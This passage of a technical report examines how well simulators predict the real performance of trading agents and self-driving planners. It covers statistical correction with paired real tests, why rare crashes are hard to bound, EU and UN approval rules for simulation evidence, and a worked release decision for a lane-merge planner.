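A better check is to group orders by their forecast cost and compare the average forecast with the average actual cost in each group. For example, orders forecast to cost about 5 basis points should cost about 5 on average. The groups have to include orders that the fund abandoned. Traders often stop buying when the price has risen too far, so leaving these orders out makes live trading look cheaper than it was.

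### Paper trading and live trading

In paper trading, an agent sees live prices, but its orders go to a program instead of an exchange, and the program calculates whether they would have traded. This tests the agent on current data without risking money. However, other traders cannot react to the agent's orders, which is also the basic weakness of log replay.

It can also give the agent trades that it wouldn't have got. Suppose 400 shares are waiting to buy at 10.00, and the agent adds an order for 100 behind them. Two things might happen next, with equal probability:

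| What happens next | Paper trade, if any sale at 10.00 fills the order | Live trade |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers sell 300 shares at 10.00, then the price rises to 10.05 | Buys 100 shares and gains $5 | Buys nothing |
| Sellers sell 1,000 shares at 10.00, then the price falls to 9.95 | Buys 100 shares and loses $5 | Buys 100 shares and loses $5 |
| Average | $0 | −$2.50 |

The agent breaks even in paper trading but loses money in live trading, even though it doesn't affect the price in either case. A paper trading program could correct this error by tracking the order's place in the queue, but it would still have to guess whether other traders would have reacted to the order.

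A backtest of a language-model trading agent may also partly test its memory. A model trained on text from 2024, for example, may have learned which shares rose that year. Suppose such an agent gains 12% in a backtest on 2024 prices, then 3% in paper trading and 1% in live trading over the same later period. The 2-point gap between paper and live trading comes from things such as fees, unfilled orders and market impact. The 9-point gap between the backtest and paper trading could come from memory, a change in the market or luck. Testing a similar model whose training data ended before the backtest period would help separate memory from the other causes.

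Running the paper and live versions on the same days also makes the comparison much more precise. If an agent's returns have an annual volatility of 20%, luck typically changes its result over three months by about 10 percentage points. If the paper and live returns have a correlation of 0.99, luck changes the difference between them by only about 1.4 points. A few months of data could therefore be enough to detect a large gap between paper and live results, but far too little to show which of several agents trades best.

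### Why robot results don't carry over to traffic and markets

Tests of robot arms have produced some of the highest published agreement between simulation and reality. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points of success, across seven tasks.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) tested eight robot-control programs in a simulator that generates video of what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. Another AI model scored the 4,186 simulated trials, which started from the opening images of real trials. The programs' simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with their real scores, and a rank correlation of 0.970. Even with only eight programs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about 0.94 to nearly 1.

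This is good evidence for that simulator, but driving and trading developers can learn very little from it. The objects on a table obey the same physics whichever program controls the arm. Drivers and traders adapt to the agent they are dealing with. They may grow impatient, give way or learn that it is cautious, so the simulator has to predict their choices as well as the physics. Robot arms also fail often enough for a few hundred trials to measure their failure rates, but cars crash too rarely for that.

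Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that even in robotics, developers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also passes on a real robot.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A developer with few real tests can combine them with many simulated ones. The method requires pairs of tests in which the same agent faces the same situation in reality and in simulation. The relevant correlation is between one agent's real and simulated results across different situations. RoboWorld's 0.989 can't be used here because it is a correlation between the average scores of different programs.

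Let $F_i$ be the real result of test $i$ and $G_i$ the result of its simulated twin, for $n$ pairs. Let $G'_j$ be the results of $k$ further simulated tests. The combined estimate of the agent's average real result is

$$\hat\mu \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i \;-\; \beta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j\right)$$

$\beta$ sets how strongly the simulated results adjust the real average. Suppose a planner makes 100 real merges, and the smallest gap to the car behind in each merge averages 9 metres. That gap averages 10 metres in simulations of those same merges and 11 metres in 10,000 further simulated merges, so the 100 real merges were probably harder than usual. With $\beta = 0.8$, the estimated average gap becomes $9 - 0.8\,(10-11) = 9.8$ metres.

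The estimate is right on average even when the simulator is biased, but only if the paired and additional situations come from the same mix of traffic. For example, if every simulated gap were 3 metres too large, the error would appear in both simulated averages and cancel out.

To find the best $\beta$, start from the variance of the estimate:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\Big(\text{Var}(F) - 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(F,G) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(G)\Big) + \frac{1}{k}\,\beta^2\,\text{Var}(G)$$

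With ample simulation, $k$ is very large and the last term disappears. The rest is smallest when $\beta = \text{Cov}(F,G)/\text{Var}(G)$. Substituting this value gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) \;=\; (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between paired real and simulated results, and $\text{Var}(F)/n$ is the variance from the real tests alone. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also derives the result for limited simulation, where $\rho^2$ is multiplied by $k/(k+n)$.

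| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance compared with real tests alone | Paired real tests that match 1,000 unpaired ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 190 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 510 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 910 |
| 0.07 | 0.995 | 995 |

The benefit falls quickly as the correlation drops. At a correlation of 0.3, even unlimited simulation saves only 9% of the real tests.

### Results from real drives and real robots

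Luo and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, applied the method to real drives and their reconstructions in the simulator that NVIDIA later identified as AlpaSim. They measured the car's distance from the nearest other vehicle in 138 real events at intersections, then added 781 simulated events. This reduced the variance of the estimated average by 82.9%, making it as precise as an average from 807 real events alone. The largest reduction possible with 781 simulated events was 85%.

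The real and simulated results correlated above 0.9, but this may be weak evidence of how well the simulator handles reactions. The same driving software produced both results in each pair. If the simulated car drives almost as the real one did, replaying the other vehicles' recorded movements will reproduce the nearest distance almost exactly. NVIDIA says AlpaSim can replay real drives with all the moving objects from the original scene.

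Luo and colleagues also tried the method on a four-legged robot. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the 200 real tests to train a model that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6%, partly because those 50 tests no longer counted toward the average.

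Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found a similar pattern with robot arms. Their method, SureSim, reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter at a correlation of 0.72 and by about a fifth at 0.59. At a correlation of about −0.05, simulation added no precision.

Under the formula, a correlation of 0.72 should give a saving of about half. SureSim saves less partly because it gives the simulated results a fixed weight, $\beta = 1$, instead of choosing the best weight from the data. With that weight, a poorly correlated simulator adds noise to the estimate. SureSim also uses wider confidence intervals that remain valid with few real trials. Badithela and colleagues tested intervals like those in *Sim2Val* and found that they could miss the true average more often than they should, because the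 variance estimated from a few pairs may be too low.

Both methods estimate only averages. Luo and colleagues note that an average can hide poor performance in particular conditions, and that real tests often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations. The pairs of simulated and real results must also come from the agent being judged.

### Why rare crashes defeat the correction

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent real trials without a crash. If its true crash rate per trial is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

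$$(1-p)^n \;=\; 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

If a vehicle completes 1,000 trials without a crash, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is still 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that a vehicle causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a developer would need 300 million miles without a death. Urtasun estimates that a truck with a human driver covers at most 100,000 miles a year, so driving that distance in one year would take at least 3,000 such trucks. For a trading agent that runs for 250 trading days without a serious incident, the upper limit is still about three incidents a year.

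The combined estimator doesn't remove this limit. If none of the paired real trials ends in a crash, every $F_i$ is zero, and the data contain no information about the correlation or the best $\beta$. The estimate of $\beta$ from the pairs is then zero, so the estimated crash rate and its apparent variance are also zero.

Setting $\beta = 1$ doesn't help. If neither the real trials nor their simulated twins include a crash, the estimate is the crash rate in the additional simulated runs. That rate could be one in a million, but 1,000 real trials without a crash are compatible with a true rate 3,000 times as high.

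The correlation between simulated and real outcomes would be low even with a perfect simulator. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a tenth of the dangerous ones end in a crash because the other driver is distracted. The simulator uses the correct probabilities but has no data on which real drivers were distracted, so it chooses distracted drivers at random. When a real situation ends in a crash, its simulated run will also end in one only 10% of the time. The correlation is about 0.1, which reduces the number of real trials needed by only 1%. Averaging many simulated runs of each situation raises the correlation to about 0.32, but that still reduces the number by only 10%.

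A developer can learn more from real trials by measuring separately how often a dangerous situation occurs and how often it ends in a crash. If logs show that one drive in 1,000 includes a certain kind of cut-in, 300 staged cut-ins without a crash would put an upper bound of about one in 100,000 drives on the crash rate from that cause. Establishing the same bound from ordinary driving would take 300,000 crash-free drives. The bound from staged trials holds only if the drivers in them react as people do on the road, and it covers only the dangers that the developer thought to stage.

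## What developers and regulators ask for before relying on a simulator

In the European Union, a government authority must approve a self-driving vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and a person chosen by a trading firm's senior management must approve a trading algorithm before its release. In both cases, the approver has to decide whether incomplete evidence is good enough, and that evidence has to match a stated use. For example, a simulator that is good enough for testing lane keeping may be useless for testing merges.

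### How the European Union assesses a driving simulator

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving automated parking and fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a fixed area or on a fixed route. A manufacturer may use simulation as evidence, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or a road, but must show that the simulator is credible for that purpose.

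It does this in a document called a simulation handbook. The table lists some of the required contents. The last column applies them to simulated drivers, which the regulation doesn't do.

| Subject | What the manufacturer has to provide | A possible application to simulated drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Records that link each result to a version of the simulator | Identify the trained traffic model behind each result |
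| Data | Evidence that the validation data cover the functions being simulated | Include people's reactions to short merges |
| Limits | Assumptions, known limitations and sources of uncertainty | State the shortest merging gap for which there is evidence |
| Sensitivity | The parameters that affect the results most | Vary how often drivers refuse to give way |
| Model structure | An estimate of the uncertainty that modelling assumptions cause, for example from comparing different approaches | Run the planner in rule-based, learned and self-play traffic |
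| Randomness | The variance of random models, and a way to repeat a run exactly | Save the random numbers used in each rollout |

Saving the random numbers makes a run repeatable without making every driver choose the most probable movement, as Hagedorn and colleagues did with SMART.

The manufacturer also chooses the metrics for comparing simulation with physical tests. The regulation's examples include speed, time to collision and the moment when braking begins. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for agreement, so the manufacturer proposes a tolerance and justifies it for the purpose of the test. If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. For example, if a car must stay at least 2 metres from others and the simulator may overstate distances by 0.8 metres, the car should keep at least 2.8 metres in simulation.

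The approval authority examines the handbook and may choose to run physical tests of the complete toolchain. It is not allowed to overrule the manufacturer's judgement of its own simulation team's expertise.

An older law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), is stricter about comparing simulated results with physical ones. It requires a physical test to check a mathematical model's results, and a validation report for the authority. The authority must also be told of any change to the model or software that is likely to invalidate the report, and may then require a new validation. Retraining a learned traffic model would presumably count as such a change.

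The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated parking in March 2026 but left the credibility assessment unchanged.

### Evidence about how simulated drivers react

The European credibility rules mention "road user interaction" only as an example, in a list of models a manufacturer may validate that also includes the road network and the weather. The manufacturer can validate one or more parts of the system, so the list alone doesn't oblige it to test simulated drivers separately.

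The rules also define two kinds of virtual testing, one in which simulated traffic responds to the vehicle and one that uses a recorded traffic situation. They don't specify when a manufacturer has to use the first kind.

An authority could still demand evidence about reactions under the more general clauses. The validation data have to cover whatever the simulator reproduces, so if it reproduces drivers' reactions to short merges, the data should include such reactions. The manufacturer also has to choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios, which is very demanding for traffic models learned from logs. However, the regulation doesn't tell authorities to apply these clauses to simulated drivers, so two authorities could reasonably ask for different evidence.

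Simulation can't replace a minimum set of physical tests, which the authority has to conduct or witness. For vehicles that change lanes, the tests include merging at the end of a lane and merging into an occupied lane. The motorway tests include entering the motorway while vehicles approach from behind at different speeds.

On a test track, soft targets and moving platforms may stand in for other road users. A test in which a platform approaches from behind at a programmed speed can validate the simulated brakes, sensors and vehicle motion, but it can't show whether a human driver would make room. Tests on public roads include motorway entries, where real people react, but the regulation sets no minimum number of merges. If 10% of drivers refuse to give way, ten independent merges have a 35% chance of including no refusals.

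After approval, the manufacturer has to report every year on the vehicles' safety and show that their performance is consistent with what was assessed before they went on the market. These reports could reveal that the simulated drivers yield too often, but only after the planner has been merging in front of real drivers.

### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, with different legal effects. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

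Global Technical Regulation 26 takes effect through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, each participating country should begin the process of adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it can't has to explain why in writing.

UN Regulation 185 covers vehicle approvals that participating countries recognise from one another. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft will be adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't be in force before the end of January 2027.

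Both texts rely heavily on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its stated use. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces a report of the forum's March session. In the report, Japan's representative explains that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

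According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft required manufacturers to document their assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. It set no fixed level of fidelity but called for better simulation where the risk is greater. London works for a company that sells simulators, so the article's emphasis on simulation is unsurprising. An amendment in the forum's June papers, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

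None of these accounts describes a separate requirement for evidence on how simulated road users react. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists other road users and traffic among the operating conditions that a manufacturer must describe. But a manufacturer can describe busy motorway traffic accurately and still simulate it with drivers who always yield.

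In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance that other road users should represent a sufficiently broad range of real behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). But the guidance also encourages manufacturers to justify their number of participants, so it probably concerns people who take part in tests, not simulated drivers.

Industry guidance has so far been more specific about sensors. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) covers models of a vehicle's sensors and anticipates similar documents for the other parts of a simulator. London's company likewise describes validating its lighting, materials and camera models.

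The UN rules may become more precise. GlobalAutoRegs lists working papers for October 2026, including a European Commission outlook on credibility and testing that covers items the first versions didn't address. According to a British paper, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, so an authority could be required to check something without an agreed way to do it.

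### Testing rules for trading algorithms

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The algorithm must not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and it must keep working effectively in stressed markets.

| Duty | What the firm has to do | Can it pass without a market that reacts? |
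|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | Check that the algorithm works correctly with the exchange's systems | Yes |
| Separate test environment | Test away from the systems used for live trading | Yes |
| Stress test | Every year, test with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months | Yes |
| Controlled deployment | Set limits on the instruments, orders, positions and exchanges the algorithm can use | Not applicable, because this is live trading |

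The stress test mainly checks capacity. If a firm's busiest period involved 5 million messages, the firm has to show its systems can handle 10 million. Those messages can come from a replay.

Firms that test with replay will find it harder to meet the duty to avoid disorderly trading. Suppose an algorithm sells because the price is falling, and its sales cause other traders to sell too. In a replay, the other traders don't react to those sales, so the algorithm may look harmless. A firm therefore has a good reason to test in a reactive market, but the regulation doesn't require one or set a standard for how the simulated traders should respond.

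A companion regulation for exchanges, 2017/584, requires them to give firms a test environment. This can be either a simulation that reproduces live conditions as realistically as possible, including disorderly ones, or a set of test symbols, which are instruments maintained only for testing. An exchange can therefore comply without offering a realistic simulation. If it does offer one, the regulation sets no test of whether the simulated market reacts realistically, for example whether prices partly recover after a metaorder.

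Controlled deployment shows how the real market reacts, but usually only to small trades. The fund in the earlier example needed nearly 13,000 metaorders to measure its average cost. Under the square-root law, metaorders a hundredth of the size have a tenth of the impact, so the fund would need about 1.3 million of them for the same relative precision, if each still took all day. Strict limits can stop a faulty algorithm from doing much damage, but trading within them provides little evidence about the market impact of full-sized orders.

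### What Waymo publishes about its simulations

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company considers replay insufficient, so it uses closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic to find and test rare events before its cars encounter them on the road.

Waymo uses an AI system called the Waymo Critic to look for poor driving in the millions of miles its cars travel each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. The system checks safety, compliance with traffic law, progress and comfort, and engineers review the most complex cases. Waymo built it partly so that its driving software would not evaluate its own performance.

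The Critic can find faults in how the tested vehicle drives, but judging whether the other drivers are realistic is a separate task. If a simulated driver makes room for a reckless merge, the merge may look safe. Waymo writes that the Critic and its calibrated driving data can precisely measure driving quality "in any scenario". In simulated interactive scenarios, that precision also depends on other road users responding realistically, and Waymo gives no measurements of this in its account of simulation and the Critic.

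Outsiders can compare the reported crashes of Waymo's fleet with those of human drivers. To check the simulator, they would also need the forecasts Waymo made before each release and results from tests comparing simulated reactions with human ones. It would also help to know how often a release passed in simulation but did badly on the road. The public Sim Agents challenge doesn't provide this evidence because it scores entrants' research models instead of Waymo's production simulator.

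Waymo has understandable reasons to keep some details secret, since the simulator is valuable and detailed test results could help competitors. But it could publish forecasts and later outcomes without releasing any software. A regulator could also examine the full evidence confidentially, as the EU's simulation handbook allows.

### A release file for a lane-merge planner

Here is an invented release file for the planner that merges into shorter gaps than its predecessor. The developer wants to use a learned traffic simulator to show that these merges rarely force anyone to brake hard.

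| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Estimate how often a merge makes either driver brake harder than 3 m/s². The planner would use gaps of 1.5 to 3 seconds on dry motorways in daylight. The limit is 2% of merges in each half-second range of gaps. |
| Resemblance result | 0.88 on held-out motorway logs, where a random driver gets 0 and a copied log gets 1. The developer had set a minimum of 0.85. |
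| Response result | In 400 driving-simulator trials with gaps of 1.5 to 2 seconds, 10% of people refused to give way. In 40,000 simulated versions, 2% of drivers refused. |
| Results across simulators | At gaps of 1.5 to 2 seconds, hard braking occurs in 0.8% of merges in learned traffic, 0.2% in Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) traffic and 4.6% in aggressive self-play traffic. |
| Real pairs | 300 supervised road merges, all with gaps of 2.5 to 3 seconds. None involved hard braking. The smallest distance to the car behind had a correlation of 0.8 with its simulated value. |
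| Uncovered conditions | Gaps of 2 to 2.5 seconds; rain and darkness; lorries and motorcycles behind; drivers who have learned how the planner behaves; the rate of rare crashes. |
| Finding that blocks release | At gaps of 1.5 to 2 seconds, simulated drivers give way too often, and correcting this puts hard braking above the limit. |

The learned simulator meets the resemblance standard and predicts a rate of hard braking well below the 2% limit, so a developer who checked only these two results would approve the release.

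The response trials show why that would be a mistake. In learned traffic, hard braking followed 30% of refusals but only 0.2% of merges in which the other driver gave way. With a refusal rate of 2%, the overall rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.30 \;+\; 0.98 \times 0.002 \;\approx\; 0.8\%$$

With the human refusal rate of 10%, it becomes

$$0.10 \times 0.30 \;+\; 0.90 \times 0.002 \;\approx\; 3.2\%$$

Based on the trials, the human refusal rate is between about 7% and 13%, with 95% confidence. Even at 7%, hard braking would occur in about 2.3% of merges, still above the limit.

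Whether the planner passes also depends on which of the three simulators is used. Their average is just under 1.9%, so reporting only the average would show a narrow pass and hide a serious discrepancy between the simulators.

People may refuse more often in a driving simulator than on the road because they can't get hurt. The planner would meet the limit if real drivers refused less than about 6% of the time, but the developer would need evidence for that lower rate, perhaps from trials with real cars on a test track, before using it to justify a release.

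The developer could make the traffic model match the trials by having 10% of its drivers refuse, but those trials would then be calibration data, so the developer would need new participants to validate the corrected model. The developer would also have to check what happens after a refusal, because real drivers who close the gap may be more dangerous than the simulated ones.

There was no hard braking in 300 independent real merges at gaps of 2.5 to 3 seconds, so the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 1%. The planner therefore meets the braking limit at those gaps in the conditions tested. If the separate evidence on rare crashes is also good enough, the developer could release a narrower version that waits for gaps of at least 2.5 seconds and keep merges into shorter gaps switched off.
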